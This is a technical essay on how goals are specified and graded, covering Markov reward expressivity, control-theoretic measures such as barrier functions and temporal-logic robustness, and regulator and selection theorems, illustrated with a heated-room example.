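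Abel and colleagues ask which of these tasks can be expressed by a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. A reward expresses a task if the values it gives to policies reproduce the task's distinctions. A policy's value is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. They prove that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment with a task that no Markov reward can express.

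One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Suppose a guard walks back and forth between a front door and a back door, locking or unlocking each one as he reaches it, and his orders are to keep exactly one locked. Let f be the reward at the front door and b the reward at the back door, with γ as the discount for one step. If he starts at the front, the value of a policy is proportional to f(action) + γb(action). Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

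f(lock) + f(unlock) + γ[b(lock) + b(unlock)],

and the two unacceptable policies, locking both doors and unlocking both, have the same total. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be worth more than both of the others.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an equivalent example with two alternating states. A reward machine, which gives the reward a small memory, can express the guard's task because the reward at one door can depend on what he did at the other. Linear temporal logic, a language for yes-or-no conditions on whole trajectories, can express it too. But the paper gives an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can express and temporal logic can't. If the environment and policies are deterministic, each policy produces one trajectory, which either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a single formula can't rank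 three policies at three levels.

Sometimes a reward can express a yes-or-no task only by adding grades to it. Suppose the guard has to keep at least one door locked, which makes three of his four policies acceptable. If all three must have equal value, locking and unlocking must be worth the same at each door, and then unlocking both is just as good as the others. If their values may differ, a reward of 1 for each locking works, but it ranks locking both doors above locking one, a preference that wasn't in his orders. Abel and colleagues prove that allowing such differences lets rewards express more tasks.

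These failures are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many such environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every case a reward could express only some of the sets. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

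Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining goals by policies, because some of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples depend on what an agent would do in states it can never reach. They start instead from preferences over gambles on histories of observations and actions. If those preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a reward that depends on the whole history can represent them. A Markov reward can represent them if and only if putting the same step t at the start of two histories also multiplies the difference in their utilities by a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1.

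The guard's orders violate this condition. If he has locked the front door, unlocking the back door is better than locking it, but if he has unlocked the front door, unlocking the back door is worse. No discount between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. The simpler goal of reaching a target set at least once satisfies the condition. The reward is 1 on reaching the set and 0 before then, and the discount is 0 once the agent has arrived, so nothing later counts.

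In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence whose meaning is a preference over policies. Different rewards can express the same preference, much as active and passive sentences can describe the same event. Likewise, target sets and utilities express the same preference when a random threshold translates one into the other.

Some preferences can't be expressed by either yes-or-no targets or a single graded score. Suppose the room's owner wants it at 21 °C, but won't accept any extra risk of fire, however small, to get there. If the target {21} has any positive probability, a sufficiently small fire risk is worth taking to move from 20 to 21 °C. If its probability is 0, the two temperatures count as equally good. The owner's preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition about odds. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh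 and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences need a reward made of two numbers in strict order of priority. The owner would compare the risk of fire first and use the temperature only to break ties.

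## How does control engineering grade performance around a target?

Random thresholds express grades by using many target sets. Control engineers more often keep one target set and measure a system's performance relative to it, using a number such as the time the system takes to reach the set, its rate of approach or its distance from the set's edge. Most yes-or-no criteria in control theory have a graded counterpart of this sort, and engineers commonly use the two together.

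The examples here treat the room's temperature as continuous. It is 0 °C outside, the room loses 0.2 °C an hour for each degree it is warmer than the outside, and the heater adds 5 °C an hour at full power.

### Reaching, staying, settling and tracking

*Reachability* means that some permitted use of the controls takes a system from its starting state into the target set, often by a deadline. At full power the room takes 2.9 hours to warm from 16 to 20 °C and 3.5 hours from 15 °C, so with a three-hour deadline only the start at 16 °C passes. The graded version of this criterion is the shortest time in which the system can reach the target set.

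Staying in a set is separate from performance around a target. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt's *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) calls a set forward invariant under a particular controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted controls would keep the system inside.

A set can fail this test because some of its states are acceptable now but lead out of the set whatever the controls do. A car that travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, so if it is 8 metres from a wall, it hasn't crashed yet but certainly will. The *viability kernel* of a set is the part from which some choice of controls keeps the system in the set forever. For the car, it contains every combination of speed and distance in which the distance to the wall is at least the speed squared divided by twice the braking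 rate. Lin and colleagues use the same formula to repair a safe region for a point that accelerates between two walls.

*Asymptotic stability* means that a system starting near the target stays near it and gets closer over time. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) defines it by requiring the distance between the state and the target set to stay below a bound that grows with the starting distance and shrinks to zero over time. An asymptotically stable set is always forward invariant, but a forward invariant set is not always asymptotically stable, as the capped bottle shows. Alex Flint's definition of optimisation, based on robustness to perturbation, also requires a system to return after a disturbance. An asymptotically stable system can keep approaching its target without ever reaching it, as a room does if the gap between its temperature and 21 °C halves every hour.

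*Exact tracking* requires the error between a system's output and a reference value, which may move, to go to zero. Suppose a heater adds 4 °C an hour for each degree by which the room is below 21 °C, and the room loses 4 °C an hour. The room settles at 20 °C, where the heater replaces the lost heat. A heater ten times as sensitive settles at 20.9 °C. Every heater of this design fails the exact criterion because it would switch off at 21 °C. The smaller the remaining error, the better the heater. A controller that also adds up past errors can remove the error completely. This is the simplest case of the internal model principle, a theorem about what a controller must contain.

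Engineers have good reasons to want yes-or-no answers. A car either hits the wall or doesn't, and a pressure vessel has a rated limit. A proof that a set is invariant shows that a system starting in the set will always stay there, which a good average does not guarantee. Someone designing another part of the machine can rely on that proof without knowing how the controller works.

### Rates and costs

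To prove stability, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number V to each state. V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory towards the target. For the room, V can be the squared distance from 21 °C. Suppose one heater halves the distance every hour and another cuts it by a tenth every hour. V falls in both cases, so both rooms are stable. Starting from 16 °C, the first room is within one degree of 21 °C by the third hourly reading, and the second by the sixteenth.

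The rate at which V falls measures this difference. V drops by 75 per cent an hour with the first heater and 19 per cent with the second. The fourth power of the distance would prove stability equally well, but it would drop by 94 and 34 per cent an hour, so a comparison of rates has to use the same function for both heaters.

A Lyapunov function V usually measures how promising a state is under a particular controller, rather than how good the state is. For a car that should stop at a line, V has to include speed as well as position, because a car crossing the line at 10 m/s will overshoot.

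*Quadratic cost* grades a whole trajectory by adding up squared errors and squared control effort:

J = Σ (eₜ² + r·uₜ²).

Here eₜ is the distance from the target at time t, uₜ is the effort, such as heater power, and r is the weight on effort. If r is zero, the cost of each reading is the negative of the room's utility at that temperature. From 16 °C, the heater that halves the error then has a total cost of 25 + 6.25 + 1.56 + … = 33.3, and the slower heater's total is 131.6. For a linear system, the controller that minimises a cost of this form applies effort in proportion to the deviation. Under standard conditions, the lowest achievable cost from each starting state is a Lyapunov function.

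Adding up costs lets good performance at one time offset the violation of a limit at another. An hour at 18 °C adds 9 to the total, so a controller that minimises the total would choose it over ten hours at 20 °C, even if 18 °C would ruin something stored in the room. Engineers therefore often impose the limit as a constraint and minimise cost within it. In one common scheme that Lin and colleagues describe, the controller takes a desired input and applies the nearest input that satisfies a safety condition.

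### How far inside the safe set?

The safety condition in that scheme comes from a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as the system nears the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) contrasts safety, which only requires a system not to leave a set, with stability, which involves driving it to a point or set.

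*Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a version for separate time steps. At each step, the next value of h must be at least 1 − η times the current value, where η is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the safe set is 20 to 22 °C and h = 1 − (x − 21)². If the room starts at 21 °C, where h is 1, and η = 0.5, the next temperature must be within 0.71 degrees of 21 °C and the one after that within 0.87. The permitted range keeps widening but never extends more than one degree from 21 °C. With η = 1, the temperature could reach the edge of the safe set in a single step.

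Lin and colleagues prove that a state with a larger h isn't necessarily safer. Given a valid barrier function, one can choose any finite number of states inside the safe set, give h any positive values and any slopes there, and still have a valid barrier function for the same set. Even the ranking of the states inside can change, so these values contain less information than ordinal utilities do. Lin and colleagues also point out that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a reward that increases with h may favour a state nearer the edge of the set over one farther away.

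Distance to the edge avoids this problem because it depends only on the set, but it ignores motion and the strength of the controls. By distance alone, a car parked one metre from the wall ranks as in more danger than the car eight metres away that cannot stop in time.

Lin and colleagues propose a measure that takes both into account, the *invariance authority demand*. It is the largest fraction of full control power needed at any point on the set's edge to keep the system from leaving. At 20 °C the room loses 4 °C an hour and the heater can add 5 °C an hour, so the heater needs 0.8 of its full power. At 22 °C the room cools back into the set without the heater, so no power is needed. The set's demand is therefore 0.8. A set is controlled invariant exactly when its demand is at most 1, so this graded measure also gives the yes-or-no answer.

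When it is −10 °C outside, the loss at 20 °C rises to 6 °C an hour and the demand to 1.2, so no controller can hold the room between 20 and 22 °C. The owner can install a heater with 20 per cent more power or lower the bottom of the range to 15 °C, where the loss is 5 °C an hour. Lin and colleagues say that no unique measure of the degree of safety exists, and they don't claim that theirs is right for every purpose.

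### From a truth value to a margin

Engineers also set requirements for whole trajectories, such as "the room must always stay within one degree of 21 °C" or "it must get there within three hours". They can state these requirements precisely in temporal logic, the yes-or-no language from the guard example, and some versions include deadlines and measured quantities.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show that a yes-or-no answer can hide how close a signal is to failing. In their example, two signals satisfy the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units, but a little noise makes one of them violate it. They define the *robustness degree* of a signal as the largest amount by which every reading could change without changing whether the signal satisfies the rule, with a minus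 sign if it doesn't. This is again a distance to the edge of a target set, but each member of the set is a whole trajectory.

That set is usually too complicated to construct, so they calculate an estimate from the parts of the formula:

1. A basic condition has a signed margin. For "within one degree of 21 °C", the margin at temperature x is 1 − |x − 21|.
2. "Not" reverses the sign.
3. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
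4. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

"Always" is thus a long chain of "ands", one for each moment, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) describes it. Donzé and Maler observe in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) that ordinary logic already follows these rules if true is +1 and false is −1. The graded version changes only the numbers for the basic conditions.

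For "always within one degree of 21 °C", the four controllers have these margins:

| | Temperature (°C) | Worst-case margin | Cost per reading, effort free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Controller B | 20 or 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Controller C | 19 | −1 | 4 |
| Controller D | 16 | −4 | 25 |

The margin separates A from B and C from D, which a record of hits and misses can't do. Shifting every reading by less than the size of the margin also wouldn't change whether the formula is true. It would stay true for A if every reading shifted by less than one degree, and false for D if every reading shifted by less than four.

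B's margin of 0 is ambiguous. Fainekos and Pappas explain that a point on the edge of a set has zero distance whether or not the edge belongs to the set, so a zero doesn't determine the truth value. Donzé and Maler count it as true, which agrees with the target set {20, 21, 22}. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive. If the room's temperature could only be a whole number, the nearest failure to 20 °C would be 19 °C, and the signed distances for the four controllers would be 2, 1, −1 and −4.

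Margins also capture some of the progress that a record of hits and misses leaves out. After three minutes, the steady heater and the late one had identical records of misses, but their margins for "eventually within one degree of 21 °C" were −1 and −4 respectively.

The calculated margin can be too cautious. Suppose the temperature must always be either between 20 and 23 °C or between 19 and 22 °C. At a constant 21 °C, each condition has a margin of 1, so the rules above give 1. But the two ranges together cover 19 to 23 °C, so the true margin is 2. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the calculated margin never exceeds the true margin in absolute value. It is exact for satisfied formulas built only from basic conditions, "and" and "always", such as A.

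These formulas also can't replace asymptotic stability. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that decays exponentially towards zero. It doesn't satisfy "eventually zero or below" because it never reaches zero.

### What the worst moment hides

Suppose a heater keeps the room at 21 °C for nine readings out of ten and lets it drop to 19 °C once. Its margin for "always within one degree of 21 °C" is −1, the same as for C, which is at 19 °C every time. One reading determines the score, and *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls the time of that reading the "critical time point". In *Average based Robustness for Continuous Time Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour, Belta and Vasile (2019) call this dependence on a single moment "locality", and they call it "masking" when the most critical part of a signal hides how well the other parts do. Both make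 it harder for a computer to find a better controller, because improving any other reading leaves the score unchanged.

"Eventually" has the same weakness. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive at some time within an interval. One is positive for much of the interval, another has a single short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the interval ends. All three reach the same maximum, so they have the same margin. Donzé and Maler therefore add a margin in time, based on how far events could shift earlier or later without changing whether the signal meets the requirement. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several measures of both kinds and proposes a combined one.

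To keep the score from depending only on the single worst moment, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2025), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, replace the minimum and maximum with adjustable averages. In one setting, described in *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026), the score for "always" is the geometric mean of the margins if they are all positive. Otherwise, the method changes every positive margin to zero and takes the ordinary average. The sign of the score still shows whether the requirement holds, but the heater with one bad reading in ten now scores −0.1, while C still scores −1.

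But the score no longer guarantees a margin of the same size. With a tolerance of two degrees, nine readings at 21 °C and one at 19.1 °C give margins with a geometric mean of about 1.5, although a drop of just over 0.1 degrees at the wrong moment would break the rule. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* offers a compromise, a score that responds to all the moments close to the worst one and never exceeds the exact margin. A planner that requires a score of 1 therefore gets a margin of at least 1. The plain minimum remains the most common choice in testing and monitoring, and for a hard safety limit the worst moment is usually the one that matters.

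### The same margin with the heater off

Margins and costs measure the result, whatever produced it. In a house where the room stays at 21 °C without heating, a heater that never switches on has a margin of 1 and a cost of 0, just like A. On the −10 °C day, a heater at full power can hold the room at 15 °C, for a margin of −5, which is worse than D's even though the room would cool to −10 °C without the heater.

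The invariance authority demand comes closer to separating the controller's effect from that of its surroundings, because it compares what the room does unaided with what the heater can do. It is 0 in the house that needs no heating. But it describes the task and the equipment, so it is the same for every controller connected to that heater, including one that never turns the heater on.

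## What do regulator theorems assume about good states?

A *regulator* is a controller whose task is to keep states acceptable. Several theorems draw conclusions about a regulator's internal structure from its success at this task, even though a heater can get perfect results without doing anything. They are early examples of what researchers now call *selection theorems*, which infer something about a system's internal structure from how well it performs. Each theorem needs its own definition of success.

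### Ashby's acceptable outcomes

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and a fixed table gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response. Only some outcomes are acceptable, such as those compatible with an organism's life. Ashby calls the set of these outcomes η, and any outcome "either is or is not in η". A regulator succeeds if its responses keep every outcome within this target set.

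Ashby also measured the amount of regulation by counting outcomes. Suppose a given response never leads to the same outcome under two different disturbances. With c possible responses, at most c disturbances can then share an outcome, so r disturbances must produce at least r/c different outcomes. Ashby calls this the *law of requisite variety*. On a logarithmic scale, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

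In the room, suppose eight kinds of weather would each produce a different one of the eight temperatures, and each setting of a heating and cooling unit shifts the temperature by a fixed amount. To keep the room in the target set {20, 21, 22}, the unit must reduce eight outcomes to three, so it needs at least 8/3 settings, or three in practice. Three are enough if one warms the room by 4 degrees, one warms it by 1 and one cools it by 1. The lower bound of 8/3 corresponds to log₂(8/3), or about 1.415 bits, which is also the information in a hit under the uniform baseline.

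But a unit with three settings, which can leave the room's temperature unchanged, lower it by 3 °C or lower it by 6 °C, can always keep the room between 16 and 18 °C, and the law gives both units the same score. Ashby treats holding a temperature within close limits and having the right limits as separate requirements. The law measures only how close the limits are, and η has to specify where they should be.

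### Certainty as success

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, also start with a set G of good events. They then mention that success can instead mean a small root-mean-square value on a numerical scale or a small entropy. They choose entropy because it also applies to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl. They define an optimal regulator as one that minimises the entropy of the outcomes.

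The three criteria give different verdicts on the controllers in the room, with the root-mean-square error measured from 21 °C:

| | Success rate for {20, 21, 22} | Root-mean-square error (°C) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A (always 21 °C) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller B (20 or 22 °C) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Controller C (always 19 °C) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Controller D (always 16 °C) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
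| Baseline | 3/8 | 2.74 | 3 |

Because entropy ignores how good the outcomes are, A ties with D, and D ranks above B.

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system's state S varies at random, the regulator produces a response R that may depend on S, and the two together determine the outcome Z. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which would reduce its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but it could just as well always use one of them, which would make its response a function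 of the state.

Minimising the entropy of outcomes can favour a bad outcome because it is already common. Suppose the goal is to have a room at 21 °C. On three days out of four, a north wind leaves the room at 16 °C whatever the heater does. On the fourth day, the heater can either leave it at 16 °C or bring it to 21 °C. Choosing 21 °C gives an entropy of 0.81 bits, and choosing 16 °C gives 0. The optimal regulator therefore keeps the room at 16 °C every day, and its success rate is 0 when it could have been 1/4.

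Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of the system when its responses are a function of the system's state. They concede that other regulators can be equally successful, but describe these as "unnecessarily complex". The proof therefore doesn't support the word "every" in their title. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects that this definition of a model is far too permissive. In one of his examples, a golfer chooses the angle of a putter on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole at any angle. The simplest regulator always uses the same angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of any variable, so the putter counts as a model of the hole's location. The regulator's success rate and the baseline success rate are both 1, so a success carries 0 bits of information.

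Thobani also points out that forcing the outcome to a bad value minimises entropy. He suggests that in many practical situations the target set is so narrow that staying inside it requires making the outcome as constant as possible. A reviewer told him that Conant and Ashby may have seen keeping the outcome constant as the hard part, and where to hold it as more a matter of choice. That is reasonable for a thermostat with a dial, since the same mechanism can hold the room at 16 or 21 °C. It doesn't help in the north wind example, where on most days the wind determines where the outcome is held.

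Entropy comes in degrees, but the theorem only covers regulators that minimise it. It doesn't apply to a regulator that cuts the entropy from 3 bits to 0.1 when it could have reached 0. A later bound by Touchette and Lloyd covers partial reductions.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby treat each disturbance as a separate draw and do not model how the world changes from one moment to the next. They also regard error control, in which the regulator responds to a deviation that has already occurred, as inferior. For example, a centre in a cow's brain increases heat production only after the blood has cooled. The *internal model principle* is about regulators that use error control and still eventually eliminate the error.

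Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, proved a version of the principle for abstract automata. He restated it using only sets and functions in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018). There, the whole system consists of an outside world, a controller and a *plant*, which is the thing being controlled, such as a room. The theorem uses the following ingredients:

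- A function α takes each joint state of the whole system to the next one.
- A function γ takes each joint state to the state of the controller.
- K is the target set, usually the joint states in which the error is exactly zero.
- Inside K there is an invariant subset, which the system never leaves once it has entered. K itself need not be invariant, since a cooling room can pass through 21 °C without staying there.
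- *Error feedback* means that as long as the system is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its current state. The error is the controller's only input, and in K there isn't any.
- *Detectability* means that someone who saw the whole sequence of controller states could work out which state in the invariant subset the system had started from.

The conclusion is that within the invariant subset no two joint states share a controller state, and the controller's states follow one another in the same pattern as the joint states. To prove this, suppose two joint states in the subset share a controller state. By error feedback, their next controller states are also the same. The system is still in the subset, so the same argument applies at every later step, and the two sequences of controller states agree forever. By detectability, the two joint states are then the same.

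For example, suppose the weather alternates every hour between mild and cold, and a heater's timer alternates between low and high. Low heat in mild weather and high heat in cold weather both keep the room at 21 °C. If the room is at any other temperature, the timer pauses for an hour, which synchronises it with the weather. After that, the timer needs no information from outside, and anyone could tell the weather by looking at it.

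Wonham assumes that the invariant subset is a global attractor, which means that every starting state leads into it after finitely many steps. The theorem therefore presupposes that the system reaches the target set, but puts no limit on how long this takes. The proof above doesn't use this assumption, so it also works for a timer that never pauses, provided the timer starts in step with the weather. If the timer started out of step, it would stay out of step forever, and the room would always be too hot or too cold.

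The theorem also doesn't distinguish between better and worse states inside K, or between near misses and disasters outside it. Widening K makes regulation easier, but it makes the error feedback condition harder to satisfy because the controller has to ignore the outside world in more states. If only 21 °C counts as good, a room that loses heat never stays in the target set with the heater that adds 4 °C an hour for each degree below 21 °C. If 20 to 22 °C counts as good, the heater still responds to temperature changes within that range, so when the weather varies, its next output depends on the weather as well as on its current output. The theorem doesn't apply in either case, however well the heater works. One could treat small errors as zero, but in a chaotic system small errors can grow into large ones.

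Random changes cause a similar problem. If the weather occasionally stayed cold for an extra hour, the self-correcting timer would fall out of step and recover an hour later. The timer would be right most of the time, but the system would have no invariant subset inside K, because a change in the weather could always push the system out of K.

Wonham does cover one kind of robustness. A second part of the principle requires regulation to stay perfect for every permitted value of some parameters of the outside world, the controller and the plant. If those parameters vary widely enough, this requirement implies both error feedback and an internal model. But a controller that regulates perfectly for 99 out of 100 parameter values fails the requirement, just as one that does so for none of them would.

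### Beliefs read off a regulating set

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem without assuming error feedback or detectability. At each step in their model, the agent's state determines its action, the environment responds by changing its state and producing a sensor reading, and the agent updates its own state. Their "good set" G is a target set of pairs, each containing an agent state and an environment state. The target can therefore concern the environment, as when a thermostat regulates a room, or the agent itself, as when an animal regulates its body temperature.

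An agent is a *good regulator* if there is a *regulating set* R that contains at least one pair, lies inside G and is forward invariant.

Suppose a room warms by 1 °C an hour with the heater on and cools by 1 °C an hour with it off, within its usual limits of 16 and 23 °C. A thermostat turns the heater off when the temperature reaches 22 °C and on when it falls to 20 °C. The heater and room cycle through four joint states: on at 20 °C, on at 21 °C, off at 22 °C and off at 21 °C. If 20 to 22 °C counts as good, these four states form a regulating set.

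An observer can use this set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. The *belief map* takes each agent state to the environment states paired with it in R. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 °C when it is on, and at 21 or 22 °C when it is off. The *normative map* does the same with G, and gives the environment states that count as satisfactory. These are 20, 21 and 22 °C, whether the thermostat is on or off.

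The interpretation is consistent only if the beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who knows that the heater is on and the room is at 20 or 21 °C can conclude that in an hour it will be at 21 or 22 °C. If the reading is then 22 °C, the thermostat turns off, and its new belief, 21 or 22 °C, is correct. If the reading is 21 °C, the thermostat stays on and its belief becomes 20 or 21 °C. This belief is less precise than the reading justifies, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information it no longer needs.

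Their main theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if one can interpret it as a "subjective good regulator", using the real environment as its model. This means that its beliefs update consistently, that in at least one of its states it believes some environment state to be possible, and that whatever it believes possible is satisfactory. The proof matches these conditions with the three properties of R:

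1. The system never leaves R if and only if the beliefs update consistently. If a pair in R is followed by agent state x′ and environment state y′, staying in R requires y′ to be one of the states the agent believes possible when it is in x′. Consistent updating requires exactly the same thing.
2. R contains at least one pair if and only if at least one belief is non-empty.
3. R lies inside G if and only if every belief lies within the normative map.

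So the beliefs and norms are just R and G in another form. But because every belief must lie within the normative map, the theorem never attributes to an agent the belief that something has gone wrong. Suppose the thermostat also has a boost setting, which does the most to warm a cold room. The thermostat uses this setting only below 20 °C, so none of the four pairs in the regulating set includes it. The interpretation can therefore only assign it the empty set as a belief, which Virgo and colleagues call "absurd".

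The definition of a good regulator doesn't require recovery either. A fragile thermostat could work identically to the original in the four-state cycle but switch the heater off whenever it reads less than 20 °C. If someone leaves a window open and the room drops to 17 °C, the original thermostat will bring it back to 20 °C within five hours of the window closing, while the fragile one will let it cool to 16 °C and stay there. With the same regulating set, both thermostats have the same beliefs and norms, and both are good regulators.

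We can include recovery in the good set, G, by adding the number of hours since the start to the environment's state. Suppose G allows any temperature for hours 0 to 4 but only 20 to 22 °C from hour 5 onwards. The original thermostat can then meet the requirement from every starting temperature. But the fragile thermostat still counts as a good regulator, because it succeeds when it starts within the range and the definition requires only that some regulating set exist. To exclude it, we would have to require a regulating set that includes a cold start.

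Using several target sets restores some of the missing grades. Of the room's five target sets, the thermostat can keep the temperature in all except {21}, while controller A can keep it in all five. This compares how tightly they hold the temperature once it is in range, but it still doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. A thermostat that lets the room leave the range for one hour every year has no regulating set, so it fails the definition just as D does. Theorems based on regret, by contrast, can allow a limited shortfall.

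### A rock and a doorstop

The internal model principle doesn't require the controller to affect anything. Wonham suggests thinking of the outside world as an orchestra, and the controller and plant as "an attentive but passive audience". Thobani argues that the principle therefore applies to systems that nobody would describe as using a model.

One of his examples is a radioactive rock by the sea, where high and low waves alternate every hour. If the first wave of the day is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. Later waves don't move the rock. Its radioactivity decays predictably, so someone who measures it can tell whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. From this and the rock's location, they can infer whether the current wave is high or low.

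After the first wave, the rock's state changes without further input from the sea, and its sequence of states identifies the sequence of waves. It therefore satisfies error feedback and detectability, and counts as containing an internal model of the waves. But if someone changed the pattern of the waves in the afternoon, nothing in the rock would change to match, whereas the timer in the room responds when it falls out of step.

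Thobani also describes a bicycle with a suspension spring riding over bumpy ground. The spring is the controller, and its length corresponds one-to-one to the height of the ground under the front wheel. Regulation counts as perfect whenever the frame is level, which happens exactly when the ground is level and the spring has no bump to absorb. Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that represent things in the world, in a form that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

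Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open, to raise a similar problem for their own theorem. The doorstop has only one state, so its belief map has only one value, the whole regulating set. In effect, it always "believes" that the door is in one of the positions from which everything will continue to go well. They accept this consequence, arguing that a theorem that applies to every good regulator has to apply to doorstops, and can do so only by allowing trivial models. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that anyone designing a regulator must build a model.

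Their example at the other extreme is a detective, who searches for clues and rules out suspects until only the culprit is left. They expect the beliefs that the theorem attributes to her to reflect what she actually knows about the case. They suggest that she differs from a doorstop because she is much more "intertwined" with her environment, but they leave a fuller account to later work. They also stress that an observer chooses the good set and the regulating set, and mention comparing such choices numerically as a possible next step.

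A good regulator may have a trivial model for this reason, but the richness of its model doesn't measure how strongly it steers. If a strong spring would leave the door open only one hour in a hundred without the doorstop, keeping it open gives a divergence of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, from the baseline, even though the belief attributed to the doorstop never changes. The rock's states match the waves perfectly, but the waves would be the same without the rock, so the divergence between their achieved and baseline distributions is 0.

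### A perfect and an imperfect controller

One can simplify the internal model principle by assuming that no two joint states in the invariant subset share a controller state. The theorem then reduces to the fact that renaming a system's states doesn't change the order in which they occur. This is more like a definition of an internal model than a discovery about good regulators, and it doesn't depend on whether the states are good.

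A later reformulation drops the target set and concerns how much an observer could learn about a system's dynamics from its controller's plans. For each joint state, the observer knows which state the controller will be in next, but not what the rest of the system will do. One example compares a perfect controller with an imperfect one. In the room, each would have three settings, which warm the air by a degree, cool it by a degree or hold it steady. The perfect controller brings the room to 21 °C and holds it there. The imperfect one changes its setting only when it has to, so it overshoots and ends up in the same four-state cycle as the thermostat. Both then stay in the target set {20, 21, 22}, but on the room's utility scale the perfect controller scores 0 and the imperfect one averages −0.5.

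Suppose the observer knows that the four states of the cycle form an invariant set. There are 4⁴, or 256, possible rules for which state follows which. The imperfect controller's plans leave two candidates for each successor, which reduces the number to 16. If the observer also knows that no two states have the same successor, only 4 rules remain. By this count, the observer learns more from the imperfect controller than from the perfect one, which ends up in a single state that follows itself, so its plans add nothing once the observer knows that this state is invariant.

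The reformulation was meant as a step towards a theorem that the more effective a controller is, the more we can infer from it about the world, for example that the warming setting warms the room. Such a theorem would need a formal definition of effectiveness, which the reformulation doesn't provide.

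## Can theorems with yes-or-no goals still measure an agent's competence?

We can define an agent's effectiveness without grading outcomes by giving it many goals, each of which it either achieves or doesn't, and comparing its success rates with the best achievable ones. The shortfall is its *regret*. Several recent selection theorems show that if an agent has low regret, its choices must contain information about how its world works. These theorems partly answer a larger open question about what strong steering implies.

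### The agent-like structure problem

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, discusses a version of this question that Thomas Kwa wrote down. If a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small region of their possible states, is it very likely to contain a world model and a search process? Wentworth defines a search process as a part of the system that takes in any of a fairly broad range of problems and returns a plan, and a world model as a part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Both parts must be largely separate from the rest of the system and interact with it only through these inputs and outputs.

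The premise is a target-set condition that does not specify which small region is the target. Controllers A and D therefore steer the room equally well by this standard.

Commenters on Wentworth's post looked for systems that steer without planning. They suggested a black hole, which pulls distant matter into a small region; a virus, which can make a whole population cough; and a computer running a prewritten program that takes over many other computers. One commenter replied that the virus and the program aren't robust, because immune systems adapt and engineers patch the flaw the program exploits. Evolution was harder to classify because it does adapt, but it is unclear which part of it would be the model or the plan.

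### A failure rate across many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single small region with a large family of goals. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent always sees the state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random.

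The simplest goal is to reach a target set now, at the next step or eventually. The set can specify actions as well as states. Goals can also be sequences of such sub-goals, or several sequences joined by "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Each trajectory either satisfies the goal or doesn't, however complicated the goal is.

Richens and colleagues call an agent *bounded*, with failure rate δ and maximum depth n, if for every goal of depth n or less

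Pr(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability that any policy could reach).

For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

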